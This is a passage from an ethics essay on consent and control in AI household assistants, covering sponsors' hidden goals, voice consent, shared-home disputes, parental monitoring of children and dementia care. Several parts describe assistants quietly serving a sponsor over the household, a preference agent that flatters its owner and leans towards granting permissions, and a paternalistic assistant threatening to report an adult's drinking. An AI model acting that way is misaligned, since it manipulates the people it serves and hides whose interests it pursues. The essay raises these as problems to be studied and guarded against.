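Two different goals can also produce the same behaviour for months. Suppose Maria thinks the assistant is there to improve her sleep, while the electricity supplier that pays for it wants lower demand in the evening. On most nights, both goals lead to the same bedtime reminder at 11:40. On a windy night, when there is electricity to spare, the supplier has no reason to send her to bed, so the assistant doesn't remind her.

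Maria needs to agree to whatever the assistant is steering her towards, because it acts inside her home and changes how she spends her evenings. She doesn't need to care why the company sells it, just as people who buy bread don't need to share the baker's goal of making money.

How easily sponsors can obtain consent depends on what they want. A utility's goal of cutting demand at peak times is at least easy to state, and a household can accept it without sharing the utility's other interests.

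An insurer that offers a discount for using a sleep assistant shares part of Maria's goal, but their interests diverge once the insurer uses the data to work out which customers will cost it money. Her agreement to "better sleep" doesn't cover that use, so the insurer should have to state this purpose plainly and ask for separate consent.

A conflict of interest may be hardest to detect when a fridge manufacturer also sells groceries. Its assistant offers to help the household eat better and then fills the shopping list from the manufacturer's own shop. In *Aretha*, a design for a voice assistant, Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues imagined similar assistants, one that picks the products with the highest markup and another that turns the heating down aggressively to save money. They planned for later versions of their own assistant to state upfront what they were optimising for. One could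 test the fridge's assistant by checking whether it ever recommends food the household already has.

### When a payment makes consent less free

Payment doesn't normally make consent unfree, since people can freely take jobs for pay. Whether a discount does so depends on what happens to people who refuse it. Two insurers could both advertise €60 off for customers who use the sleep assistant. The first charges everyone €600 a year and lowers the price to €540 for those who accept. The second raises its ordinary price from €600 to €660 and then gives the €60 back to those who accept. A customer who refuses the first offer still pays €600, but one who refuses the second pays €60 more than before to keep her bedroom private.

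The first insurer can end up in the same position as the second without intending to. If the healthiest customers take the discount, the remaining customers cost more to insure, and the ordinary price rises. After a few years, refusing the discount may look like an admission of bad health.

A family that can't pay its heating bill will find it difficult to turn down a €60 discount for accepting monitoring. The offer doesn't seem to take away their freedom, since it gives them an option they didn't have before, and banning it wouldn't help them pay the bill. But their agreement is much weaker evidence that they don't mind the monitoring than it would be if they didn't need the money. It therefore seems better to allow the discount but restrict what companies can ask for in return. A company could pay people to delay charging a car, but not to accept a microphone in the bedroom or a lock on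 the heating in winter.

The payment may also go to someone other than the person being monitored. If the policy is in Jonas's name, he receives the €60 even though the sensor under the mattress monitors Maria. She can still refuse, but then he loses the money and knows that she is the reason. A sponsor that pays for access to a whole household should get each adult's agreement separately and shouldn't tell the account holder who refused, although in a two-person home the account holder can work it out.

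### Eight seconds to decide

In 2021 Amazon began letting people give Alexa apps access to personal data by voice, without switching to a phone. Alexa reads out the permissions, and the user says "I approve" or "no". Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, argue that this undermines several conditions of consent. If the user says nothing for eight seconds, Alexa asks again, which pressures her to answer. The request also comes in the middle of a task. In Amazon's example, the user has already told a taxi app where she wants to go, so a refusal probably means starting again with another app. The sample exchange takes about twenty seconds and still leaves out who made the app. Users also couldn't withdraw their consent by voice.

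They argue from earlier research and the text of the law, so their paper doesn't show how often people agree to things they would rather refuse. In their later study, specialists from universities, industry and the public sector supported some of the remedies, including spoken commands for withdrawing consent. The specialists also wanted requests for consent to come in a voice clearly different from the one outside apps use, so that a dishonest app couldn't imitate it.

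Users may not like the separate voice. *Privacy by Voice* (Sabir, S.B. and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 21 people and then tested spoken privacy notices with 160. Participants preferred to hear a notice in the default app voice, before the app asked for any data. A household assistant could easily follow the timing preference, which would let Maria decide about the television on Sunday afternoon instead of at midnight. The voice preference is a weaker guide, because a notice in a voice people like can still be easy to fake.

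### Expiry and renewal

Consent can also become outdated when a person's circumstances change. Maria may have agreed to the sensors when she worked early shifts, and she now works days. Asking her to renew every permission monthly would not solve this, because with five permissions on each of six devices she would get 30 requests a month and would soon approve them without listening.

Seymour and colleagues suggested checking in with users in the weeks and months after they first agree. The experts in the 2023 study were sceptical. One predicted that users would tire of the requests and stop paying attention, and another thought asking once should be enough. They were judging voice apps that mostly collect a name or an address, and for those they are probably right, since a home address doesn't become more sensitive over time. But a lock on someone's television, or software that infers their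 mood, has more serious effects and is more likely to continue after the reason for it has gone.

How often the assistant asks to renew a permission should depend on what the permission allows. Permission to detect motion in the hall could last until something changes, while permission to infer someone's mood could expire after a month, like Maria's lock on the television. The assistant should also ask again when it gets a new sponsor or sensor, when an update lets it draw a new kind of conclusion, and when someone moves in. If nobody answers, the permission should lapse, because otherwise a company could renew it for years by asking when people are unlikely to respond.

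Designers can build some consent requirements into the software. In *SHACR* (2026), a system for resolving conflicts between home automation rules, a language model can explain a conflict and propose a repair but can't apply it without the user's explicit approval. In a shared home, someone would still have to decide which user's approval counts.

The experts preferred general rules that people set once, such as one that lets only transport apps have their location. Such rules would reduce the number of consent requests, but one expert said "you can't just collect blanket consent". The rules are hard to reconcile with the GDPR because a person who sets one doesn't yet know who will use the data or for what purpose.

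### An agent that answers for you

An AI agent that knew Maria's preferences well could apply them to each request as it came in. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), a small study from July 2026, gives some reason to be careful about this. Fell had 12 people in the UK help build agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description and compared their own answers to three scenarios with the agent's. If the answers were too far apart, they refined the description and tried again. Fell then put a new set of scenarios to the people and the agents separately.

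Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The separate check gave much worse results. Some agents agreed with their owners about nearly everything, but at least one took the opposite side almost every time. People sometimes chose neither option, which the agents never did. One scenario proposed slowing down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides on this, it was the agent that supported the slowdown.

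Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had watched their agent improve on a few examples, and they had put work into it. They liked answers that stated their views more clearly or made them sound more considerate than they had been. Some then changed their minds to match the agent's answers. This preference shift accounted for part of the agreement and made the agent look more accurate than it was.

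The study is too small to show how common any of this is. People also answer the same unfamiliar question differently from one week to the next, so some of the mismatch isn't due to the agent. The study had no comparison group that received a finished agent, so participants could have trusted theirs because its answers were fluent rather than because they had helped build it.

Still, it matters for consent which way the agent errs. One that leans towards accepting the grid operator's requests would grant permissions that its owner would have refused. The participants worried about agents supplied by energy companies, and all of them initially wanted one that acted only with their explicit permission. A cautious version could refuse requests on Maria's behalf but never accept them. If it refused one by mistake, she would lose a feature until she noticed, whereas accepting one by mistake could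 put a recording of her bedroom on somebody's server.

### People who agreed to nothing

So far, somebody has at least asked Maria for her consent, but many occupants are never asked. One man in Colorado, for example, said he had never joined the programme that locked his thermostat.

The obligations of the person who administers the agent to others in the home depend largely on how easily they can leave. A host can tell a dinner guest about the camera and offer to switch it off, and the guest can decide whether to stay. A relative who visits for a fortnight also needs to be able to turn up the heating. A tenant whose landlord controls the thermostat can refuse only by moving out, so a clause in the lease is poor evidence of consent. The landlord should ask for consent separately and let a tenant who refuses keep the flat on the same terms.

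Domestic workers have even less room to refuse. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 of them in the UK, all of whom dealt with AI cameras or speakers both at work and in their own homes. Several felt unable to turn down a job in a heavily monitored household or challenge the monitoring, because they could lose their job or visa, or end up on an agency's blacklist. The paper calls their consent "largely nominal". Contracts might mention only "CCTV" or "security systems", which few people would take to include software that detects a crying baby. Workers feared that employers would use the software's logs to judge how fast they had responded to the crying.

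One worker found that her employer's speaker still stored the name of the woman who had the job before her, and wondered what it would keep about her. Another worker had seen an employer slap a colleague after a camera showed the colleague using her phone. When the employer demanded the worker's own phone, she handed it over at once.

Some participants also saw advantages in the cameras, because footage could settle a dispute about what had happened with a child. One worker persuaded an employer to move a camera out of a bedroom. The study relies on workers' accounts and included no interviews with employers or inspections of the devices. It therefore can't show how often employers behave like this, but it does show that a signature can be very weak evidence of consent.

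Limits that apply regardless of consent would help these workers more than a better consent form. He and colleagues propose banning surveillance in bedrooms and bathrooms and deleting or anonymising a worker's data when the job ends. They also want indicators that show, without an app, when a device is recording or analysing. Under these limits, an employer could still monitor the front door, and the worker would have some privacy without risking her job.

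In an abusive relationship, even asking for consent can be dangerous. Someone who is afraid of her partner will press yes, and a recorded no gives him something to be angry about. He et al. cite research by Stephenson and others on the problems victims face when they try to detect and stop abuse carried out through smart devices. A consent screen does not solve these problems, which include devices that are hard to understand and often jointly owned by the couple, and weak legal and practical support.

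It would help more if a victim could find out which devices are monitoring her, and who has access, without using her partner's account. Withdrawing her consent shouldn't send a message to his phone. Even then he may notice that the data have stopped, so some people will be safer leaving the assistant running until they have a plan to get out.

### A dispute over one camera

Most disagreements at home are milder. Suppose Jonas wants the living-room camera on all day because burglars broke into the flat downstairs. Maria doesn't mind it filming an empty room but doesn't want it on while she is at home. Amina, who cleans on Wednesdays, doesn't want it to film her working.

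If the owner decides, the camera stays on. Products with a single administrator roughly follow this rule, which has the advantage of always giving an answer. But buying a camera doesn't give Jonas a claim over what Maria does in front of it. The rule also tends to give control to whoever already has it. One of the domestic workers said her father was the only administrator in the family home because he saw himself as its head.

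If anyone may veto the camera, a single objection turns it off for everyone. That protects Amina if she dares to object, but it also lets one person remove something that others need. For example, a violent man who still has access to the household's account could veto the doorbell camera that records him.

A household might set rules for each room, such as allowing a camera in the hall but not in the living room. Everyone can remember such a rule, and Amina can check it by looking around. It works less well in a studio flat, or if burglars enter through the living room, where there is no camera.

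If the system follows the strictest preference, the camera runs only when everyone accepts it, which here means when the flat is empty. Jonas gets nearly all the protection against burglars he wanted. The system needs a signal when someone is home, but a switch by the front door can provide it without identifying anyone.

For cameras, following the strictest preference in the home seems the best of the four options, with a complete ban on cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms to protect anyone who can't safely state a preference. That rule doesn't work for a thermostat. If Jonas wants 18°C and Maria wants 22°C, neither preference is stricter, and giving both a veto leaves no permitted temperature. They would do better to heat rooms separately or take turns.

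An AI agent could also weigh everyone's interests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, express this as choosing the action *a* with the highest weighted total, w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …, where U is how good the action is for each user and w is that user's weight. Say the camera is worth 5 to Jonas and −8 to Maria. With equal weights the total is −3, so the camera stays off. If Jonas gets double weight because he is the administrator, the total is 2 and the camera goes on. The result depends on who sets the weights. The formula also allows hard limits that no total can outweigh, and the ban on bedroom cameras should be one of them.

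Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on simulated office conflicts in which a chief executive's instructions overrode an engineer's. The models followed instructions much less well when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. Newer models have probably improved. But ranking people by authority is ill-suited to a home, because a model that did it perfectly would let the owner decide for everyone else.

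In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) study a situation closer to family life. They trained a small language model to deal with several members of a household at once and tested it on a staged conflict at midnight. A child wanted to play something noisy, an adult wanted to celebrate, a neurodivergent adult wanted support and some quiet, and an older person wanted the television, lights and music off. They report that the model gave all four a considerate answer, while set-ups with a different model for each person often produced nonsense. In a wider test, 36 users gave the app an average of 4.2 out of 5.

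This is thin evidence that the model is fair. Most of the test data were synthetic, and another language model did much of the scoring, with generous minimum scores when it failed. The abstract gives a fairness score of 90% against 85% for the alternatives, but the introduction gives 82% against 61%. The study also compared one model with several, rather than a veto with an owner's decision, and a kind reply to four people at midnight doesn't settle whether the music should stop.

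One participant complained that an assistant always answered his wife first, and a child said that it had listened only to her dad about movie night. An older participant didn't know why it had helped a grandson with his game before dealing with a medication reminder. The husband suggested a log of whom the assistant helps first, so that everyone gets a turn. The log would be easy to add, and it could show whose request the assistant put first without revealing what anyone had asked for.

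## Monitoring and controlling children

Maria can tell Jonas that she doesn't want the assistant managing her evenings. Her six-year-old nephew Leo can say the same to his mother, but few people would think his objection should decide the matter, because left to himself he would stay up until he fell asleep.

Even Mill opposed paternalism only towards people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children. Young children often don't know what their choices will lead to, and can't easily stop themselves even when they do. Interfering with such choices is soft paternalism, the kind that is easiest to defend. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far parents may go, until what age, and whether a machine may act for them.

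Leo's sister Nora is 11 and his brother Sam is 16. Their mother, Clara, administers the family's assistant. A setting that is sensible for one of her children can be wrong for another.

### Why a parent's authority shrinks

Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989). It recognises that parents may direct and guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". So Clara's authority over a decision should shrink as the child becomes able to make it. Children become ready for different decisions at different ages. Nora may be able to plan her homework but unable to put down a game designed to keep her playing. The convention also gives children who can form a view the right to express it, and requires adults to give that view weight according to the child's age and maturity.

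Joel Feinberg, whose idea of soft paternalism applies easily to young children, also argued in 1980 that they have a "right to an open future". He thought adults hold some rights in trust for a child. A baby can't walk down the street yet, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so later.

A household assistant could keep a record of a child's tantrums and moods until the child is 18. A young child can't agree to that, and may not want the record to exist when later applying for a job or an insurance policy.

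Critics of Feinberg reply that every upbringing closes off some futures, since a child who spends her afternoons on the violin won't become a gymnast. That seems right, and it rules out any duty to keep every option open. But a more modest version of the child's right to an open future is still defensible. Clara can steer Leo towards music without creating a permanent file on him, and hardly any adult would want such a file.

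Children also need practice at controlling themselves. If the assistant ends every game for Nora until she leaves home, she will start university without ever having had to stop one herself. There is as little evidence for this as there is for adults, but parents already teach many skills by gradually withdrawing help, and self-control is probably no exception.

### What a parent can delegate

Suppose Nora hits Leo and Clara sends her to her room. Clara knows that Leo provoked his sister yesterday too, and she can listen to Nora's side and relent after ten minutes. An assistant that locks Nora's tablet when it detects shouting has much less information.

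A timer can enforce limits without anger or favouritism, and children may argue less when a tablet always turns off at eight. Many parents already enforce similar rules by hand. *Parental Monitoring of Early Adolescent Social Technology Use in the US* reports interviews with 31 parents, all but one of whom restricted their children's devices. Some made children do chores to earn screen time, and one mother shut down the internet on her son's device once he had finished his homework. Software that did this at a time she had chosen would raise few new objections.

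Clara can therefore delegate enforcing a clear rule much more safely than judging whether a child has done something wrong. The designs in Google's application often go beyond enforcement. In one example from Fadell and colleagues, the system notifies parents after five uses of foul language, or after two when a babysitter is in charge. In another, it finds "I'll be home by 5:00" in someone's texts, checks the sender's location and travel time, and reports when the sender can no longer keep the promise.

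If Sam sent that text, the report would reach Clara before he had a chance to ring and say he was late. Ringing is one way he can show Clara she can trust him. The system would also have had to read his messages to find the promise. The mischief detector is even less suitable for delegation, because most of its alerts could be false.

Parents have authority over children for the children's benefit, so when Clara delegates to a company, she can't pass on a power to use Leo for somebody else's benefit. She can let the company's software turn off his tablet, but that doesn't entitle the company to study his voice to sell him toys. Parental control apps need deep access to a child's phone, and some abuse it. *Assessing parent privacy awareness and coping appraisals* describes audits that found third-party trackers in many of these apps, as well as functions for taking remote screenshots and listening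 to calls.

### The grounding policy

Google's application includes a "grounding policy", which someone with sufficient privileges can activate by voice or on a screen. The system then limits electronic devices, or what they can show, in whichever room the grounded child is in, and can do the same in rooms it associates with the child, such as a games room. It tracks the child's location and notifies the supervisor if the child leaves the place of punishment, such as the bedroom. At a set time, a "lights out" mode turns off the lights and devices there.

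An administrator could probably build much of this today from motion sensors, smart plugs and an AI agent.

Limits that follow a grounded child have a flaw, whatever the child's age. If Sam is grounded, Nora's film could stop when he sits down next to her. She would soon tell him to go away, so the system would make her help enforce a punishment she had nothing to do with.

The policy has almost no good use for Leo. Punishing a six-year-old is meant to teach him something, and by bedtime he may no longer connect the dark room with what he did at lunch. The dark could also frighten him. Tracking him is unnecessary because an adult should be within earshot anyway. He needs to hear the explanation from his mother. He can contribute only his version of what happened, so there is good reason for a person to be there to hear it.

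Nora can understand a penalty that lasts until tomorrow. If she has been using her tablet under the covers, turning it off for an evening is proportionate and reveals nothing new about her. Following her from room to room would be excessive, and would record every trip to the bathroom. Before imposing a penalty, Clara should listen to Nora's side and tell her the reason for it and when it will end. Fadell and colleagues' policy includes none of these steps and offers no way to appeal.

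The policy suits Sam worst. He is 16 and will soon run his own life, and he may need his desk lamp to finish an essay. If he has driven home drunk, Clara has a serious reason to act, but taking the car keys would protect people far better than turning off his lights. He is old enough to help decide the consequence, and he might well suggest a stricter one than Clara would.

A defensible version would turn off only the child's own devices, at a time announced in advance, and would not control the lights or track anyone. Clara could do this with an ordinary timer.

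### Benjamin's phone

In the other design, a household administrator has decided that a boy, Benjamin, should spend more time outside and less on electronic devices. Household cameras can show whether he is indoors and whether he is using a device, and his phone can report its location and usage. When he makes no progress, the phone shows a reminder and locks. After 15 minutes outside he can see a countdown, and after 30 minutes the phone unlocks.

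This is better than grounding because the aim is good for most children, the rule is clear, and Benjamin can end the lock himself by doing something enjoyable. But the administrator set the goal, and Fadell and colleagues don't describe Benjamin agreeing to it or being able to challenge it. He has no obvious recourse if there is a thunderstorm, he sprains an ankle, or a camera mistakes him for his brother.

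The table shows what the same rule would need in order to be reasonable for Clara's children.

| | Leo, 6 | Nora, 11 | Sam, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strong, since he can't plan his own exercise | Good, if she really gets too little | Weak, since he can plan his own afternoon |
| Intrusiveness | Low, if an adult is outside with him and the lock is on a shared tablet | Low with a timer she starts herself, high with cameras | High, since his friendships depend on the phone |
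| Explanation | "Garden first, then the tablet" | The reason, and what the system records | The reason, and the evidence that he has a problem |
| Child's say | He picks the game | She helps set the minutes and the exceptions | The rule needs his agreement |
| Appeal | He tells the adult beside him | She asks Clara and gets a quick answer | He can lift the lock and discuss it afterwards |

Nora could cheat by starting the timer and staying indoors. If the system used only her phone's location, she could leave the phone on the doorstep for half an hour, since it is locked and she can't use it anyway. Preventing this cheating would require cameras. It seems better to let her cheat occasionally, since half an hour outside isn't important enough to justify filming her, and Clara can check on her by looking out of the window.

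There is also some evidence against using screens as a reward. In *Prospective associations between media parenting practices and adolescent video game use*, Nagata, Sportsman and colleagues (2026) followed 7,407 American adolescents who were about 13 at the start. Parents rated their own practices on a four-point scale, and the adolescents reported their gaming one and two years later. Each extra point for using screens to control behaviour, for example as a reward, was associated with about 10 more minutes of gaming per weekend day. Each extra point for limiting screen time was associated with about 8 fewer minutes, and each extra point for monitoring it with about 4 fewer.

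These differences are tiny for teenagers who played for three or four hours a day at weekends. The researchers adjusted for earlier gaming, household income and other factors, but parents may offer screen time as a reward because their child is becoming keener on games. The result is a weak reason to prefer a plain limit to Benjamin's bargain, and it doesn't show that the bargain backfires.

### What control software offers and what children think of it

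In *Parental Control Vs. Teen Self-Regulation*, Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) examined 75 Android apps for keeping teenagers safe online. They identified 42 different features and found that the apps strongly favoured parental control. According to KPBS (2017), 44% of the features were for monitoring and 43% for restriction, while under 1% helped teenagers control their impulses. Such an app can keep Nora off a website, but it won't do much to prepare her for being Sam's age.

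Children mostly dislike parental control apps. *Safety Vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) analysed 736 public reviews of 37 apps that children and teenagers aged 8 to 19 had written. They gave the app one star in 76% of the reviews. They complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. They were more positive about apps that gave them some control.

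Children who are content with an app have little reason to review it, so 76% is probably much higher than the share of all users who hate such apps. A child may also give an app one star because it works as intended. But the complaints about privacy and trust are worth taking seriously, especially since designers could address them.

Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Protection or Punishment?*, compared 58 parental control apps and found that they differed mainly in how finely parents could adjust the controls, how much the child could see, and how much they supported conversation between parent and child. Fine adjustment matters in a home with children of different ages. Google lets people limit Gemini for Home's answers on sensitive topics for guests or for everyone. If Clara chose "everyone" to protect Leo, Sam might not get an answer to a question about contraception.

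### Whether monitoring and control work

Thirty reasonably careful studies published between 2010 and early 2021 looked at the effects of parental controls. Seventeen found some benefit, most often less exposure to risks such as pornography or cyberbullying. Twelve found no change in at least one outcome, six found that children lost opportunities such as socialising online, and eight found harm, such as family conflict. Some studies are counted in more than one of these groups. The benefits were generally small, and twenty of the studies were surveys, which can't show whether the controls caused the outcomes.

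A large randomised trial in Chile gives better evidence. Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2017), in *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, sent weekly texts for 14 weeks to 7,700 parents whose children, in seventh or eighth grade, had received free laptops and internet access. Some parents learned how much their child had downloaded and how this compared with a typical child. Others got an offer of help with the laptop's parental controls, and a control group got only a message expressing hope that the child would make good use of the laptop.

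The information reduced children's internet use by 6 to 10%, and the effect continued after the texts stopped. The offer of help with the controls had no significant effect. Only 15% of parents responded to the offer, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit among those who used the software. However, Gallego and colleagues saw no change even in the days just after parents installed the software.

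This is encouraging for a less intrusive kind of assistant. Clara learns much less about Nora from a weekly total than she would from a list of websites, and she decides whether to say anything. Training parents in digital safety seems to help too, since a meta-analysis by Zgambo (2025) found that it reduced children's screen time. Neither result shows that the children were safer or happier, because they could spend an hour online on homework or on something harmful.

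The Chilean texts also had more effect when they came on unpredictable days. An assistant could exploit this by reporting on Nora at random, but then she would never know when she was free of the reporting.

The effect of restrictions also appears to depend on age. *Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use* found that restrictions were associated with less internet and smartphone use at ages 10 to 12 but were less effective for older adolescents. This fits the idea of evolving capacities, but older adolescents may simply be better at getting round the controls.

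### Tracking teenagers

So many parents now track their teenagers' locations that it is hard to study what life would be like without tracking. *Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers* found that, among 2,736 American families with children aged 14 to 17, 76% of parents had tracking switched on and 34% checked it daily. Parents who checked about once a week reported the best family relationships. Teenagers whose parents checked several times a day had markedly more behaviour problems, but parents probably check more often on a child who is already in trouble. Families in which parents tracked openly got on better than those in which they tracked secretly, but the good relationships may have come first.

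*Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) surveyed 525 parent-adolescent pairs in the Netherlands. Almost all the parents used some form of digital tracking, and 65.7% tracked location. Overprotective parents tracked more, but the study found no robust link between tracking and adolescents' anxiety, depression or feeling that they lacked autonomy. This counts against the more alarming claims about surveillance.

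About a quarter of the adolescents said location tracking was not okay. Acceptance had risen since a smaller survey in 2019. This could be because families now handle tracking better, or because teenagers who have grown up with it no longer expect anything else. In the second case, their acceptance is partly a preference shift and is weaker evidence that tracking is justified.

*Beyond Restriction*, a study of Chinese adolescents, found slightly more cyberbullying among those whose parents restricted their internet use. The correlation with bullying others was 0.11, so restriction accounted for about 1% of the variation (0.11² ≈ 0.012). Even this weak correlation could mislead, because restrictions might provoke bullying, but parents might also impose them after finding out that their child has bullied others.

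*Likes, lies, and oversight* covered 686 adolescents and found no significant link between parental monitoring and cyberbullying. Adolescents who hid more of their social media use were more likely to be victims, with 77% higher odds for each extra point on the concealment scale. Only about 24 of the 686 were victims, so these estimates are very uncertain. If heavy monitoring drives children to hide things, it could leave them less safe, but this study can't show that it does.

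### When monitoring could save a life

The best argument for monitoring is that it may prevent rare disasters. A psychologist in Scientific American's *How GPS Tracking of Teens 24/7 Impacts Parent-Child Relationships* says parents have fentanyl, school shootings and trafficking in mind. Supporters quoted in WJXT's *Tracking teens when safety becomes surveillance* (2026) say tracking helps parents find a child in an emergency and respond faster.

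Studies of average well-being can't refute this. Suppose that each year one teenager in 1,000 has an emergency in which a location signal brings help in time. A study of 2,736 families would include about three such emergencies, too few to affect the averages, but ten million teenagers would have 10,000 a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good real ones, but parents can reasonably worry about something the surveys can't detect.

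But the same argument could justify a camera in Sam's bedroom, since he might collapse there, so Clara needs to ask how much extra protection each step gives. Being able to see his location in an emergency, with Sam notified each time she looks, would help her find him if he didn't come home. Checking it twenty times a day would add protection only in the few cases where she had no other reason to worry.

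WJXT also cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the claim that parental monitoring can reduce risky behaviour such as substance use. "Monitoring" in this research often means knowing where a child is and who their friends are, and parents learn much of that from conversation. Boele and colleagues point out that adolescents who tell their parents more tend to be better adjusted, and that better-adjusted adolescents also tell their parents more. If tracking replaces those conversations, Clara could know where Sam is without knowing that he is frightened of someone there.

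Parents can often protect small children by securing a hazard instead of monitoring the child. A lock on the cupboard with the bleach protects Leo without recording anything about him. Google's application includes sensors that detect alcohol or poisonous chemicals, and an alert when Leo opens that cupboard would be easy to justify.

A specific threat can justify much more. If Sam had recently tried to kill himself, Clara could reasonably lock up the medicines and, with advice from his doctor, monitor him closely for some weeks. Sam should know about these measures, and Clara should set a date to review them. It would be harder to justify secretly searching his messages for years because teenagers in general are at risk, and doing so might teach him not to write to anyone when he needs help.

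### What the law requires

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child advised in its 2021 General Comment 25, on the digital environment, that parents' monitoring should be "proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities". It warned that careless use of tracking technology could stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up sensitive information. A general comment is authoritative guidance for governments, but it doesn't bind Clara or the company that made her assistant.

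American federal law concentrates on companies and younger children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, if their online service is aimed at children that young or they know the user is one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its rule under the act in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the service can't work without the disclosure. They can't keep the data indefinitely, and the rule now expressly covers voiceprints and facial templates.

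In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also barred it from improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete. An assistant that learns from Leo's voice for years raises the same retention problem on a larger scale.

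These rules give the rights to the parent, so they don't help a child whose parent watches too closely. They also don't cover Sam, who is over 12.

The UK's Children's Code, a statutory code of practice on data protection, applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, including many connected devices. If a service lets a parent monitor a child's activity or track their location, it should give the child an obvious sign when this is happening and an explanation suited to their age. Location tracking should normally be off by default. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend a similar sign, but they apply to online platforms such as social networks, which excludes many household assistants. The EU also bans some AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age.

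An obvious sign would rule out secret tracking by products that follow the code. It wouldn't give Sam any way to object.

### Assent and appeal

Doctors and researchers often ask for a child's assent, or agreement, in addition to the parent's permission. Assent has less authority than an adult's consent, but a child's refusal still matters. Leo can't assess a data policy, but he can say that he doesn't want the speaker in his bedroom, and Clara could easily move it. Nora can help write the rules for her tablet. Monitoring Sam should normally require his agreement, unless there is a specific and serious danger.

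The Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) gives consent too much weight by treating it as what separates helpful oversight from controlling surveillance. If Sam can have a phone only if he accepts tracking, he will accept, and Clara will learn very little about what he thinks of it. She would learn more by offering him the phone either way and then asking.

Appeals should go to a person. Nora's tablet could have a button that sends Clara a short message, such as "It's raining" or "That wasn't me", along with whatever the system recorded. If Clara doesn't answer within half an hour, the lock should open, because an hour of games Nora hasn't earned does less harm than an unfair punishment. Limiting automatic unlocking to once a day would stop Nora from pressing the button all afternoon. Sam could also name a second adult, perhaps Maria, to hear his side when he and his mother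 can't agree.

None of this protects a child from a cruel parent, who can ignore every appeal. Locks should therefore never block calls to children's helplines, just as they may not block calls to emergency numbers, and neither kind of call should appear in the record that the administrator sees.

Clara could also try loosening the controls. For a month each summer, Nora's tablet might show her how long she has played but never lock. The old limit can return in September if she ends up exhausted and miserable, or end permanently if she manages. By the time Sam is 18, Clara should have handed his account over to him, and he should be able to delete everything the assistant has recorded about him.

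## Older people and adults with cognitive impairment

Clara should hand over control as her children become more able to run their own lives. Families of older people often face the reverse, when a parent who has run his own life for sixty years begins to lose some abilities. They can easily take over too early, or take over things he can still do himself.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Paternalistic AI* asks readers to imagine that they are thirty and taking a long bath after a stressful day. After half an hour, alarms go off because sensors have alerted their family that the bath is taking longer than usual. Later, they pour a glass of wine and get a smartwatch message saying that they have also had wine on previous days, which may affect their life insurance. The message warns that the assistant will notify their family and doctor unless they put the wine back and go to bed.

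Many people see this arrangement as sensible protection for an 80-year-old, though few 30-year-olds would put up with it. Part of the difference is reasonable, because an 80-year-old is more likely to fall in the bath and less likely to be able to get up, so someone should check sooner. Even then, the assistant could ask through a speaker whether the person is all right, and call the family only if there is no answer.

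Alcohol may be riskier at eighty, especially with certain medicines. That is a good reason for the agent to tell the man about the medicines, but not to report him for drinking wine. "Stop or I'll tell your daughter" is a threat at any age, and the remark about insurance suggests that a sponsor's interests are also involved.

The scenario introduces a paper that its author wrote with Tenzin Wangmo and Constantin Vica. They argue that age bias enters AI systems through designers' beliefs and through data. On their account, this bias can do harm even if nobody dislikes older people. The stereotype portrays older people as warm and likeable but also forgetful and fragile. That combination produces pity and a wish to help, which lead to paternalism. Designers then build this attitude into products, which reinforce it.

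Falls become more common with age and every alarm needs some threshold, so a designer could fairly defend a shorter bath timer for older people. But age is only evidence about a risk, and it doesn't settle who gets to decide about that risk. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* similarly questions whether labelling all older people as vulnerable is always in their interest.

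### Capacity for one decision at one time

Maria's father, Henrik, is 80, lives alone and has early Alzheimer's disease. Maria is thinking of installing an assistant in his house, and this time she would be the administrator.

Whether someone else may overrule a person's choice depends on that person's capacity to make the particular decision at the time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information briefly can be enough. Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and neither old age nor an unwise choice is enough to show otherwise.

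Henrik may therefore be able to decide about wine but not about selling his house. He may also understand at breakfast that a night-time walk is dangerous, but not understand this at 3 am. An assistant with one setting for "user has dementia" would miss these differences, because it would use the diagnosis alone to judge his capacity for every decision at all times.

Sensor data is poor evidence of mental capacity, because a sensor can detect that someone has poured a third drink but not whether they weighed the decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a carer from liability only if she has taken reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity on the matter, and reasonably believes both that they do and that her action is in their best interests. If an assistant locks a door at 3 am based on a judgement the carer made one afternoon, she should at least have checked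 beforehand how the person is at night.

### Helping him decide or deciding for him

In a supported decision, Henrik makes the choice with help, while in a substituted decision someone else chooses for him. To support him, the assistant might explain two options slowly and with pictures, in the morning when he is at his best, with a friend beside him.

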